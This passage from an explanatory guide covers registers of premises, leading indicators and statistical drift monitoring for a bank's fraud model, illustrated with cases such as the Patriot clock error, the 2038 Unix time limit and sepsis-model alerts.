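The register is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs. Suppose it takes £20,000 of the bank's staff time each year, and discovering a false premise late costs £500,000 more than discovering it early. The register pays for itself if it leads to more than one early discovery every 25 years. The premises it omits change this calculation only if the register makes people less alert to them.

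In three past failures, somebody had identified the premise, but nobody went back to it when conditions changed. Ariane's engineers had analysed the horizontal bias, and the designers of TCAS knew they were relying on pilots' training. Leveson and Thomas describe the third case, in which a chemical company established in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and the company's plants had two explosions related to it. The engineers who designed the next plant still assumed the catalyst was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident.

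These cases don't show how often a register would help. Investigators study them because there was an accident, and once an accident has exposed a premise, it is easy to overestimate how well people understood it beforehand.

A register can also become too long to use. Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 important assumptions are clearly too many, but they advise planners to include too much at first and shorten the list later. They expect the list to grow with each round of planning, and they think missing a premise in one round matters less than neglecting the most important ones already on the list.

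### What AI documents record

AI developers already record some premises in their documentation. A model card briefly describes a model, usually covering its intended use, how it was tested, the results and its known limitations. Dataset documentation explains where the data came from, when they were collected and who labelled them. Some systems also have a statement of intended operating conditions, such as the roads, weather and speeds a self-driving car is designed for.

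These documents are a good place to look for premises, but they mostly describe the model and its data at release. A model card for the bank's model might give the dates and fraud rate of the training data, but probably not the number of reviewers. The documents also tend to state facts rather than the premises a register needs. For example, a card might say that the bank trained the model on payments from 2024, which will always be true, but somebody still has to write down the premise that today's payments resemble those from 2024.

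Much of the rest may not be in any official document. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies related to monitoring machine-learning systems, reports that engineers typically choose monitoring rules by their own judgement and often record these decisions only in Slack conversations or personal notes. One such rule raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, which implies the premise that this share is normally stable. If the engineer leaves, colleagues still have the alert but not the reason for it. The finding comes from interviews and case studies, so it does not establish how common the problem is, but it is a good reason to search alert settings and old messages too.

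### A register for the card-fraud model

The bank's register might begin with these six premises. The details are invented, and the limits are missing because the bank has to set them separately.

| Premise | Evidence and date | Owner | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person at a device makes each payment | None; the team took it for granted in 2024 | Head of digital payments | Customers say that an AI agent made a payment the bank blocked |
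| About 0.2% of payments are fraudulent | Confirmed frauds in the 2024 training data | Head of fraud analysis | The monthly rate of confirmed fraud moves away from 0.2% |
| Customers report nearly all frauds within 60 days | Dates of complaints, checked in March 2024 | Disputes manager | More complaints arrive after day 60 |
| The mix of merchants resembles that of 2024 | Payments by type of merchant in 2024 | Card product manager | One type of merchant grows quickly, or a new type appears |
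| Upstream systems send the same data in the same format | Interface specification from January 2024 | Head of data engineering | Another team announces a change, or empty fields become more common |
| Reviewers can reach every referred payment within two hours | Queue times from June 2024 | Head of the review team | The bank releases more payments that nobody has reviewed |

Each entry is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "about 0.2% of payments are fraudulent", rather than a topic such as "fraud rate". The owner should be someone likely to notice a change early, which is often not the person who built the model. For example, the bank labels a payment as genuine if nobody has disputed it within 60 days. The disputes manager sees when complaints arrive, so is likely to notice if they start arriving later than that.

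The premises also depend on each other. Suppose the model sends 80% of frauds and 0.5% of genuine payments to the reviewers. Of every 100,000 payments, 200 are fraudulent, so the reviewers receive 160 frauds and 499 genuine payments, or 659 in total. If the fraud rate doubles to 0.4%, they receive 320 frauds and 498 genuine payments, or 818 in total. This adds about a quarter to their work, which could make the premise about the two-hour limit false even if nobody leaves the review team.

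The model learned from its data that thieves test a stolen card with a small purchase, but the register omits this premise. To find it, analysts could run the model without data on earlier small purchases and measure how many more frauds it misses. If it misses many more, the bank should add the premise to the register.

The premise that a person makes each payment is also easy to overlook, because in 2024 it probably seemed too obvious to write down. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a customer's behalf, can make it false. If a customer asks an agent to book a trip, the agent might complete the payment form within a second, at four in the morning, from a data centre in another country. The bank trained its model on payments by people, so the model may wrongly flag this payment as theft. If the bank adjusts the model to accept payments by agents, the model may also accept payments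 by thieves who use agents.

How serious this is for the bank depends on the agents' share of its own payments and on where they shop, and surveys of how many people shop through agents don't measure either. Suppose that travel sites receive 5% of the bank's payments, and that agents make 1% of the bank's payments, all on travel sites. Agents then make one in five of the payments on travel sites, so the model could be failing badly there while its overall results barely change.

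The bank could count the payments in which an agent identifies itself, but an agent that works through the customer's browser may look just like the customer. Complaints about blocked payments would reveal some of these agents, though not the ones whose payments went through. The bank could also phone a small random sample of customers and ask whether they made a recent payment themselves. It would have the answer within days, but has to wait 60 days to learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

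## How to choose which premises to watch and set limits for them

The bank's register has only six premises, so its staff can watch them all. A large system may have hundreds, and watching each one takes time. The people responsible therefore have to choose which premises to watch and set a numerical limit for each, at which they will act.

### Dewar's five steps

Dewar's assumption-based planning has five steps. Planners list the premises, pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, define signposts for them, plan *shaping actions* to help keep them true, and plan *hedging actions* to prepare for their failure. In Dewar's example, someone plans to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

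Almost any premise could fail eventually, so Dewar and colleagues consider only events that could plausibly happen before a chosen date. For the fraud model, that date might be the end of 2027, when the bank expects to replace it. To find such events for the US Army, they asked 16 experts at RAND to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. Because the experts knew nothing about those 30 years, they could not simply extend current trends. One question was whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions with military force. The Army's plans assumed that it would play a primary role in keeping the world stable, which might no longer be true if the United Nations had become that strong.

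If the list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues rank the premises by risk, which is roughly a premise's importance multiplied by its probability of failing. They advise planners to delay this step as long as possible because it removes events that merely seem unlikely, as the disappearance of the Soviet threat to Europe once did.

A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. The United Nations example is ambiguous because even if the UN intervened in three of the next four conflicts, planners could still disagree about whether it had taken over the Army's role. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell found a better signpost while considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The project depended on high gas prices, which could collapse if European countries dropped an informal agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners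 reasoned that the countries would drop it only if there were a political opening in Moscow, and they listed people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

Shell had also hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and by not buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. The story comes from a book by the strategist Peter Schwartz, who had good reason to choose a success, so it does not show how often signposts work.

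No organisation can take every action at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking whether there will be a warning before the premise fails, and whether it will come early enough to complete the action. If so, the action can wait for the signpost. If there will be no warning, the action can wait only if the organisation could complete it quickly after the failure. For example, if the bank needs six weeks to train extra reviewers but would have only one week's warning of a backlog, it should train some of them now.

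### Leveson's version for safety

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adapts Dewar's method to accidents. Its *leading indicators* are warning signs that a safety premise has failed or become dangerously weak.

Companies, especially in the petrochemical industry, have spent decades looking for a few indicators that would work everywhere, such as the maintenance backlog or the number of small leaks. Leveson sees little progress and suspects that no such set exists. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem either. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle programme before it lost Columbia, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident.

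She instead derives each indicator from a premise of the particular system. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA designed an independent authority to approve exceptions to its technical requirements. The authority could work only if engineers asked for approval, and they might stop asking if approval took too long. A suitable indicator is therefore how long the authority takes to decide, which would be of little use at an organisation without such an authority.

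Leveson also rejects probability estimates for choosing which premises to watch. She argues that analysts can estimate probabilities well only when the future resembles the past, and that they often leave out human error and software because they cannot quantify them. When different groups assessed the same system, their results differed widely. Analysts estimated that a certain battery failure on the Boeing 787 would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

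She asks only whether the premise could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than estimating a probability. If it could, it stays on the list. She concedes that plausibility is a stand-in for likelihood, but thinks people make fewer errors choosing between two categories than producing a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million.

Leveson's test still depends partly on probability, because it lets engineers ignore events that are possible but extremely unlikely, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, and they have to judge how unlikely is unlikely enough. It also sorts premises into only two categories, so it can't rank 200 vulnerable ones. She ranks those by the severity of the harm, which works if a few harms are much worse than the rest but doesn't help when the harms are similar. Her test seems best for deciding which premises to remove from the list, where a wrong estimate does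 the most damage. Rough probability estimates are less dangerous for ranking the premises that remain, because one ranked too low is still on the list at the next review.

Several biases can still distort the choice. People judge an event more likely if they can easily recall examples, so they may watch whatever has been in the news. They underestimate slow, cumulative changes compared with dramatic ones. They often stop looking for causes after finding the first, and they pay more attention to evidence that supports what they already believe. Leveson recommends a structured procedure and worst-case analysis, which should reduce these biases but won't remove them.

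People may also refuse to believe an indicator once it shows trouble. Leveson therefore wants each indicator to come with its premise, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if the premise has failed. Managers should agree on that action beforehand, while they have less reason to deny the problem, and someone independent of the project may need to do the checking. Before the 1984 toxic gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, the operators had switched off the unit that kept the chemical cool and then raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, which removed the chance of an early warning.

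There is some evidence that the approach is practical. Dokas and colleagues used a related method at a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, of which the staff had been using only six. The plant adopted 14 of the signs because its managers and staff thought them important. The method therefore found signs that experienced people had missed but considered useful once they saw them, though it would take years of records to establish whether the signs prevent accidents.

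### Safety performance indicators for automated vehicles

Engineers who work on automated vehicles connect measurements to premises more strictly. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated premises, that a system is safe for a given use. The engineers divide its main claim into smaller ones. In an example from Koopman (2021), the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians depends on the claims that it detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them.

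The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*. According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, such an indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. For example, if the safety case claims that the vehicle detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians from 40 metres away, the percentage it detects from that distance would qualify, with 99.9% as the threshold. If that percentage fell to 99.5%, the engineers would know which part of their argument had failed. A count of emergency stops would not qualify on its own, because it has no threshold and is not tied to a claim.

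Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to precede it, such as a backup system activating unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The response to a crossed threshold depends on the risk, and ranges from lowering the vehicles' speed or keeping them out of certain areas to withdrawing the whole fleet. A larger fleet leaves less time to respond because it exposes more people to the risk each day.

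A claim can also be false while its indicator stays within its threshold. For example, if every sensor misses a pedestrian, that person never enters the detection statistics. Ratiu and colleagues propose a further alarm for when an accident happens but no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. It would show engineers that their indicators are inadequate, but only after the accident.

A vehicle can also appear to break a claim that it meets. Suppose it misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average, the most the claim allows. About a quarter of samples of 1,000 encounters will still include two or more misses by chance. A threshold therefore needs a minimum sample size as well as a value.

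### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

A limit is most useful when engineers can calculate where a premise fails. The *margin* is the distance between present conditions and that point. In one case from the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had the data to calculate the margin but did not do so.

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was protecting the area but never engaged the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The designers had expected a Patriot to defend against aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the Gulf, the Army usually kept the batteries in permanent positions, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

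After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next. The system then looked only at a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction required the time in seconds, but the clock counted tenths of a second, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer had room for 24 bits and cut off the rest. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was too small by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. The error per tick was therefore

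0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. The range gate shifted away from the Scud in proportion to the error. Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a shift of 20% after eight hours, or 2.5% an hour, so the system would fail after about 20 hours. The table uses GAO's figures for the error and the shift.

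| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Margin (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | −80 |

The shifts imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,700 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.

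Skeel points out that the clock error alone should have been harmless. The computer needed only the time between two radar pulses, so if both times were wrong by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other would cancel the error. He reports that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to help the Patriot with fast missiles, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full error remained. If he is right, the premise that both times had the same error became false when programmers updated only part of the software.

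The Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more. They corrected the software but did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said a software change was coming. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

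The warning did not define "very long". A crew whose battery had run for two days without obvious trouble could reasonably have thought the phrase meant weeks. The officials saw no need for more detail because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. So the warning depended on the same untested premise about users as the original design. With a limit of 20 hours, they could have told crews to restart every ten hours, leaving a ten-hour margin. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

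This might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But it would have removed the known reason that this battery never engaged the missile, and it would have taken a few minutes a day.

### Premises with a calculable end date

Engineers can calculate years ahead exactly when some premises will fail. Many computers use the Unix clock, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970. As Hackaday's *The Epochalypse* (2025) explains, programmers traditionally stored the count as a signed 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The clock will reach this number at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, an unrepaired system will read the date as 13 December 1901.

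GPS satellites number the weeks with a counter that returns to zero after 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. A receiver therefore has to work out which cycle it is in. If it places every date in the 1,024 weeks after a starting date set by its maker, it will get the date wrong when that period ends. Two models with different starting dates can fail in different years even though they use the same satellites.

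A repair can have its own end date. Some programmers handled the year 2000 problem by keeping two-digit years and changing how their programs read them. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was quicker than widening every stored date, but it failed in 2020 in programs that still used it.

The date of failure is often not the date by which somebody has to act. A program that handles future dates meets the limit early. For example, a 30-year loan made in February 2008 ends after the Unix clock does. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Bug de l'an 2038* reports that industrial products have already had trouble with security certificates that expire after January 2038. The latest date to begin a repair is

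end date − how far ahead the program looks − time needed for the repair.

If a program looks ten years ahead and its owners need two years to repair it, they should have started by January 2026.

The end date also depends on the device's clock being right. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* describes research by Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino, who warn that an attacker can cause the failure today by setting a device's clock to 2038, for instance with a false GPS signal. Dover Fueling Solutions has confirmed that its petrol station tank gauges are affected and has released a fix. The premise to record is therefore that the device's clock will never show a date after 19 January 2038, which can become false at any time.

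Repairs to the main operating systems are well advanced. A 64-bit clock will last another 292 billion years. According to Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now*, Linux has supported 64-bit time on 32-bit computers since 2020, and 64-bit Linux never had the problem. Current Apple devices use 64-bit time, and no version of Windows released this century is affected. TechSpot reported that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, would switch to 64-bit time with its "Trixie" release, even on old 32-bit hardware.

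But computers also store time outside the operating system, in applications and file formats that may still use 32 bits. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, software updates cannot easily repair a limit built into a file system's structure. Small computers inside other equipment are even harder to fix, because their owners often can't update them. Umbelino has found hundreds of thousands of potentially affected devices on the internet, and many others are not visible from there.

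People disagree about how bad 2038 will be. Umbelino (2026), in *Forward to the Past*, expects a simultaneous worldwide event that could be catastrophic. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, many scattered malfunctions are more likely than one large failure. The second view fits better with the repairs already made and the different times at which programs reach the limit. But nobody has counted the affected devices that remain, and Umbelino, who works for a security company, says nobody knows where all of them are.

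### Limits for the card-fraud model

All six premises in the bank's register pass Leveson's test, because each could plausibly fail before the end of 2027, so the bank needs another way to rank them. For each premise, it could estimate how much it would lose between the day the premise failed and the day someone happened to notice. These figures are invented.

| Premise | Extra loss per day | Days until noticed | Loss before anyone notices |
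|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes each payment | £3,000 | 120 | £360,000 |
| Customers report nearly all frauds within 60 days | £2,000 | 120 | £240,000 |
| About 0.2% of payments are fraudulent | £3,000 | 60 | £180,000 |
| Reviewers reach every referred payment within two hours | £15,000 | 7 | £105,000 |
| Upstream systems send the same data in the same format | £40,000 | 2 | £80,000 |
| The mix of merchants resembles that of 2024 | £500 | 90 | £45,000 |

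A change in the data format does the most damage per day, but the bank would notice it within two days anyway, so watching for it can save at most £80,000 per failure. If the premise about people became false, the bank would lose much less per day but might not notice for months.

The ranking treats the six failures as equally likely, which they probably aren't. The first estimate may also be too high because AI agents are so often in the news. But even if the true loss were half the estimate, the premise would tie for second place, so the bank should still watch it. The bank can't set a sensible limit until it phones its sample of customers to find out how many payments agents make.

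The bank can set limits now for the premises about reviewers and late reports. Each premise needs two limits. At the *alert limit*, somebody investigates and starts to prepare. At the *stop limit*, the bank stops relying on the premise and switches to a fallback it has already arranged.

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments in its busiest two hours, and that its reviewers can examine 800 referrals in that time. As before, the model refers 80% of frauds and 0.5% of genuine payments. If p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, the number of referrals is

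R = 100,000 × [0.8p + 0.005(1 − p)] = 500 + 79,500p.

At the usual fraud rate of 0.2%, R is 659, which leaves a margin of 141 referrals. R reaches 800 when the fraud rate is about 0.38%. The bank needs 60 days to learn the fraud rate but can count referrals the same day, so it should set the limits on referrals.

The stop limit is 800. If referrals exceed it on any day, the bank holds large payments until the customer confirms by text message, instead of releasing them automatically after two hours. The alert limit has to leave six weeks to train extra reviewers. If referrals have never risen by more than 15 a week, they could rise by 90 in that time, so the alert limit is 710. The bank should compare the weekly average of daily referrals with the alert limit, because chance alone would push referrals above 710 on about one day in 40.

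For late reports, the stop limit depends on how many mislabelled frauds the bank will accept in the data it later uses to retrain the model. In March 2024, 2% of fraud complaints arrived after day 60. If the bank can tolerate 5%, it sets the stop limit there and waits 90 days before using the labels whenever the share is higher. The alert limit could be 3%. With 30,000 fraud complaints a month, 2% is 600 late complaints and 3% is 900. Chance would rarely move the 600 by more than about 50, so 900 would be a real change.

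This measurement is slow because the bank has to wait well past day 60 to count the late complaints. It could also track the share of complaints that arrive between days 31 and 60, which would probably rise first. Neither figure includes customers who never complain.

The disputes manager owns this premise and will usually be the first to see the figure approach 5%. The manager will also have to explain any delay in retraining, so somebody outside the department should approve any change to the limit.

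## How to detect that a machine-learning model's data have changed

The bank's register includes the premise that the mix of merchants resembles 2024's, and the fraud model relies on many similar premises that nobody has written down. Any of them can become false without the bank noticing unless it checks the data for changes. Statistical tests can find many such changes, but every test misses some kinds, and most can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

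### Three kinds of drift

Let X stand for everything the model receives about a payment, such as the amount, the merchant and the time, and let Y stand for the right answer, fraudulent or genuine. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination occurs. It has two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

P(X) is how common each kind of payment is, and P(Y | X) is how likely a payment of that kind is to be fraudulent. Drift can change either of these, or P(Y), the overall share of payments that are fraudulent.

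If customers start to buy their groceries online, the distribution of the model's inputs, P(X), changes. The bank can detect this the same day because it needs only the payments, not the correct labels. But an online grocery payment may be no riskier than it was in 2024, and the model may still handle it well.

P(Y) changes if, for example, the police arrest a gang and the share of fraudulent payments falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. Before the arrest, 160 of the model's 659 referrals per 100,000 payments were frauds, so its *precision*, the share of referrals that are frauds, was about 24%. If it still refers 80% of frauds and 0.5% of genuine payments, it refers 80 frauds and about 500 genuine payments per 100,000, and its precision falls to 80/580, or about 14%. The model is as good at detecting fraud as before, but the reviewers spend more of their time on innocent customers. Comparing the inputs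 would hardly reveal this, since only one payment in a thousand is different. The bank has to count confirmed frauds, or at least track how many referrals turn out to be frauds.

The same arithmetic applies in hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tests a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of about 32,000 hospital stays. The model flagged 62% of those stays and 12.4% of the others, but because sepsis was rare, only 14.5% of the flagged stays involved it. At a hospital where sepsis was half as common, a model with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be right in about 8% of the stays it flagged.

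A change in P(Y | X), which practitioners usually call concept drift, is the hardest to detect. Suppose that in 2024, 1,000 of every 100,000 payments came soon after a small purchase on the same card, and 150 of those were fraudulent. Thieves then switch to another kind of payment. If genuine customers happen to make 150 more payments that follow a small purchase, and 150 fewer of the kind thieves now make, every statistic about the inputs stays the same. But the fraud rate among payments that follow a small purchase has fallen from 15% to zero. The model still relies on the old pattern, so its accuracy falls, and the bank can discover this only by comparing the model's predictions with records of which payments were fraudulent.

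The three kinds overlap. If fraud becomes half as common but otherwise looks the same, the risk of a payment that follows a small purchase also falls, from 15% to about 8%. Similar names can also refer to different changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, while *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses "label shift" for a change in how often each right answer occurs. The difference matters because a data field going blank can change a model's predictions even if fraud is as common as before.

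### Comparing inputs with a reference period

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to measure how far the values of a variable have moved. Analysts divide the values from a reference period into bins and compare the share of payments in each bin with the share now. If eᵢ is the share in bin i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

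Suppose the analysts chose four bins for the payment amount so that each held 25% of payments in 2024. The shares are now 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from the smallest amounts to the largest. The bins contribute 0.071, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.137, which gives a PSI of about 0.23. More than half of this comes from the drop in the share of the largest payments. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as minor and one above 0.25 as major, so 0.23 is worth investigating.

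The rule of thumb is only a convention, and it does not account for sample size. With four bins and 30 recent payments, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.1.

A significance test does allow for sample size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares two windows of data, such as 10,000 payments from 2024 and 10,000 from this week. For every possible amount, the analysts calculate the share of payments at or below it in each window, and they then find the largest gap between the two shares. If nothing has changed, the gap will exceed

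1.63 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

only about 1% of the time, where n and m are the numbers of payments in the two windows. With 10,000 in each, this limit is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. If half of the 2024 payments were for £20 or less and 54% of this week's are, the gap is at least four points, so the test raises an alarm.

With a million payments in each window, the limit shrinks to 0.23 points. The test will detect changes far too small to matter, and a bank with millions of customers will find that almost everything has changed. So it makes sense to use a test to rule out chance and a measure such as PSI to judge the size of the change.

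Even a tiny change can be serious, though. When thieves stop making small purchases first and genuine customers behave as before, the payments that follow a small purchase fall from 1,000 to 850 in every 100,000. The PSI for this input is about 0.00025, one four-hundredth of the level considered minor under the rule of thumb, but the model has lost its main clue to three-quarters of the frauds. A significance test on 100,000 payments would probably detect the drop, which is nearly five times the typical chance variation. However, it would also detect an equally large change in shopping habits, and the result would not distinguish the two.

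### Limiting false alarms

Suppose the bank tests 200 inputs every day at the 1% level. If nothing has changed, it should still expect two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The usual correction is to divide the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% for each. The bank then has a false alarm on only about one day in 100, but the tests become less sensitive. In the example with 10,000 payments in each window, the gap would have to exceed 3.3 points instead of 2.3. Because the bank runs the tests every day, it would still have three or four false alarms a year. Real payments would cause more, since people shop differently at weekends and before Christmas.

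*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore benign changes, and that people should be able to monitor a model continuously without raising the false alarm rate. It therefore proposes testing whether a measure such as the model's error rate has become significantly worse, rather than whether the data have changed. The tests use confidence intervals that stay valid however often people check them.

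A simpler test with the same kind of guarantee works like a bet. Suppose the reviewers settle every referral the same day and the bank can tolerate a precision of 20%, a little below the usual 24%. The bank starts with an imaginary £1. After each referral, it multiplies its money by 0.7 if the payment was fraudulent and by 1.075 if it was genuine. These factors come from comparing a precision of 14% with one of 20%, since 0.14/0.20 = 0.7 and 0.86/0.80 = 1.075. If precision is exactly 20%, the bet is fair:

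0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1.075 = 1.

If precision is higher, the bank loses money on average. It raises the alarm if its money ever reaches £100.

In a fair or losing game, a gambler who cannot borrow has at most a one-in-100 chance of ever turning £1 into £100. The bank can therefore check after every referral for years, and the total chance of a false alarm will still be at most 1%. If precision falls to 14%, the money typically grows by about 1.2% per referral and reaches £100 after about 375 referrals, which is fewer than the model produces from 100,000 payments.

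During a long run of good results, the imaginary money dwindles to almost nothing, so it takes a long time to recover when precision falls. The bank can solve this by starting again with £1 every Monday. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for the whole year, it would raise the target to £5,200, which takes about 700 referrals to reach instead of 375.

The test depends on finding out quickly whether a payment was fraudulent. The bank can do this only for referred payments, so the test gives no information about the frauds that the model lets through.

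### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Garg and colleagues propose a method, Average Thresholded Confidence, that uses a model's confidence in each of its answers to estimate its accuracy when no recent correct answers are available. Suppose the bank has another model that sorts customers' emails by topic. Analysts test it on emails that have known topics and were not used in training, and find that it sorts 90% of them correctly. They then look for the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of these emails, say 0.7. Next, they run the model on this month's emails, whose topics nobody has checked. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 82% of them, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

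In tests on image and language datasets, Garg and colleagues found that this method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. But it works only if the model's confidence falls roughly in step with its accuracy, and nobody can verify that without knowing the correct answers.

They also prove that no such method can work for every kind of drift. Even if analysts knew the old joint distribution and the new P(X) perfectly, these would be consistent with many versions of the new P(Y | X), and so with many levels of accuracy, which is why every method has to assume something about what has stayed the same.

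The fraud model shows why this choice matters. If referrals fall from 659 to about 580 per 100,000 payments, and nobody knows yet which of them are frauds, the fall has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Frauds per 100,000 payments | Frauds referred | Precision | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud has halved but looks the same as before | 100 | 80 | 14% | 20 |
| Thieves have learned to evade the model | 200 | 80 | 14% | 120 |
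| Fewer payments look suspicious, but those that do are as risky as before | 181 | 141 | 24% | 40 |

The first explanation is label shift, in which frauds and genuine payments each look the same as before and only their proportions change. The third is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of payments changes but each kind is as risky as before. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example and show that a method that is right under one of these assumptions is wrong under the other.

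The reviewers can soon tell whether the third explanation is right, because they see how many referrals are frauds. But they can't distinguish the first from the second, even though one would be good news and the other a disaster. The model's confidence wouldn't help either, because if thieves have learned to pass as ordinary customers, the model will classify their payments as genuine with high confidence.

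Phoning random customers would take too long. Of every 1,000 payments that the model let through, about 0.2 would be frauds if fraud has halved and 1.2 if thieves are evading the model, so the bank would need many thousands of calls. It would do better to compare the number of early complaints with past numbers. Suppose a quarter of all complaints arrive within ten days. The model normally misses 40 frauds per 100,000 payments, so about ten complaints per 100,000 payments normally arrive in that time. The bank will receive about five if fraud has halved and about 30 if thieves are evading the model. This comparison also assumes something, that customers complain as promptly as they used to.

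### How quickly models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured ageing in four common types of model. Their 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from a later date. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training. The models became worse with age in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

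All the models were reasonably accurate at first, and Vela and colleagues had excluded datasets with abrupt changes. Some models still failed suddenly after performing well for a long time. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year while a linear model remained accurate. Vela and colleagues concluded that people cannot use data drift alone to explain why models fail or to decide when to retrain them.

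They are right that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. A random forest, for instance, averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a share price higher than any it has seen, whereas a linear model can. Their stronger claim, that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, is less convincing, because screening the datasets for abrupt changes in the value to be predicted does not rule out a gradual change in how that value relates to the inputs. The 91% is also not a failure rate for models in general, since 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports and shares.

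A ratio of errors does not show how much harm a model's ageing does. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained to predict sepsis in intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, of whom about 11 would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in its own period.

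A monitor that compares each month with the one before would probably never detect a gradual decline. The reference period therefore has to stay fixed, even though this causes more alarms about harmless long-term trends.

### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of Covid-19

In early 2020, hospital data changed within weeks. Many US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from electronic records and alerts staff if it is high. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

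Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first Covid case, 953 of 10,159 patients set off an alert on an average day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. There were 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts.

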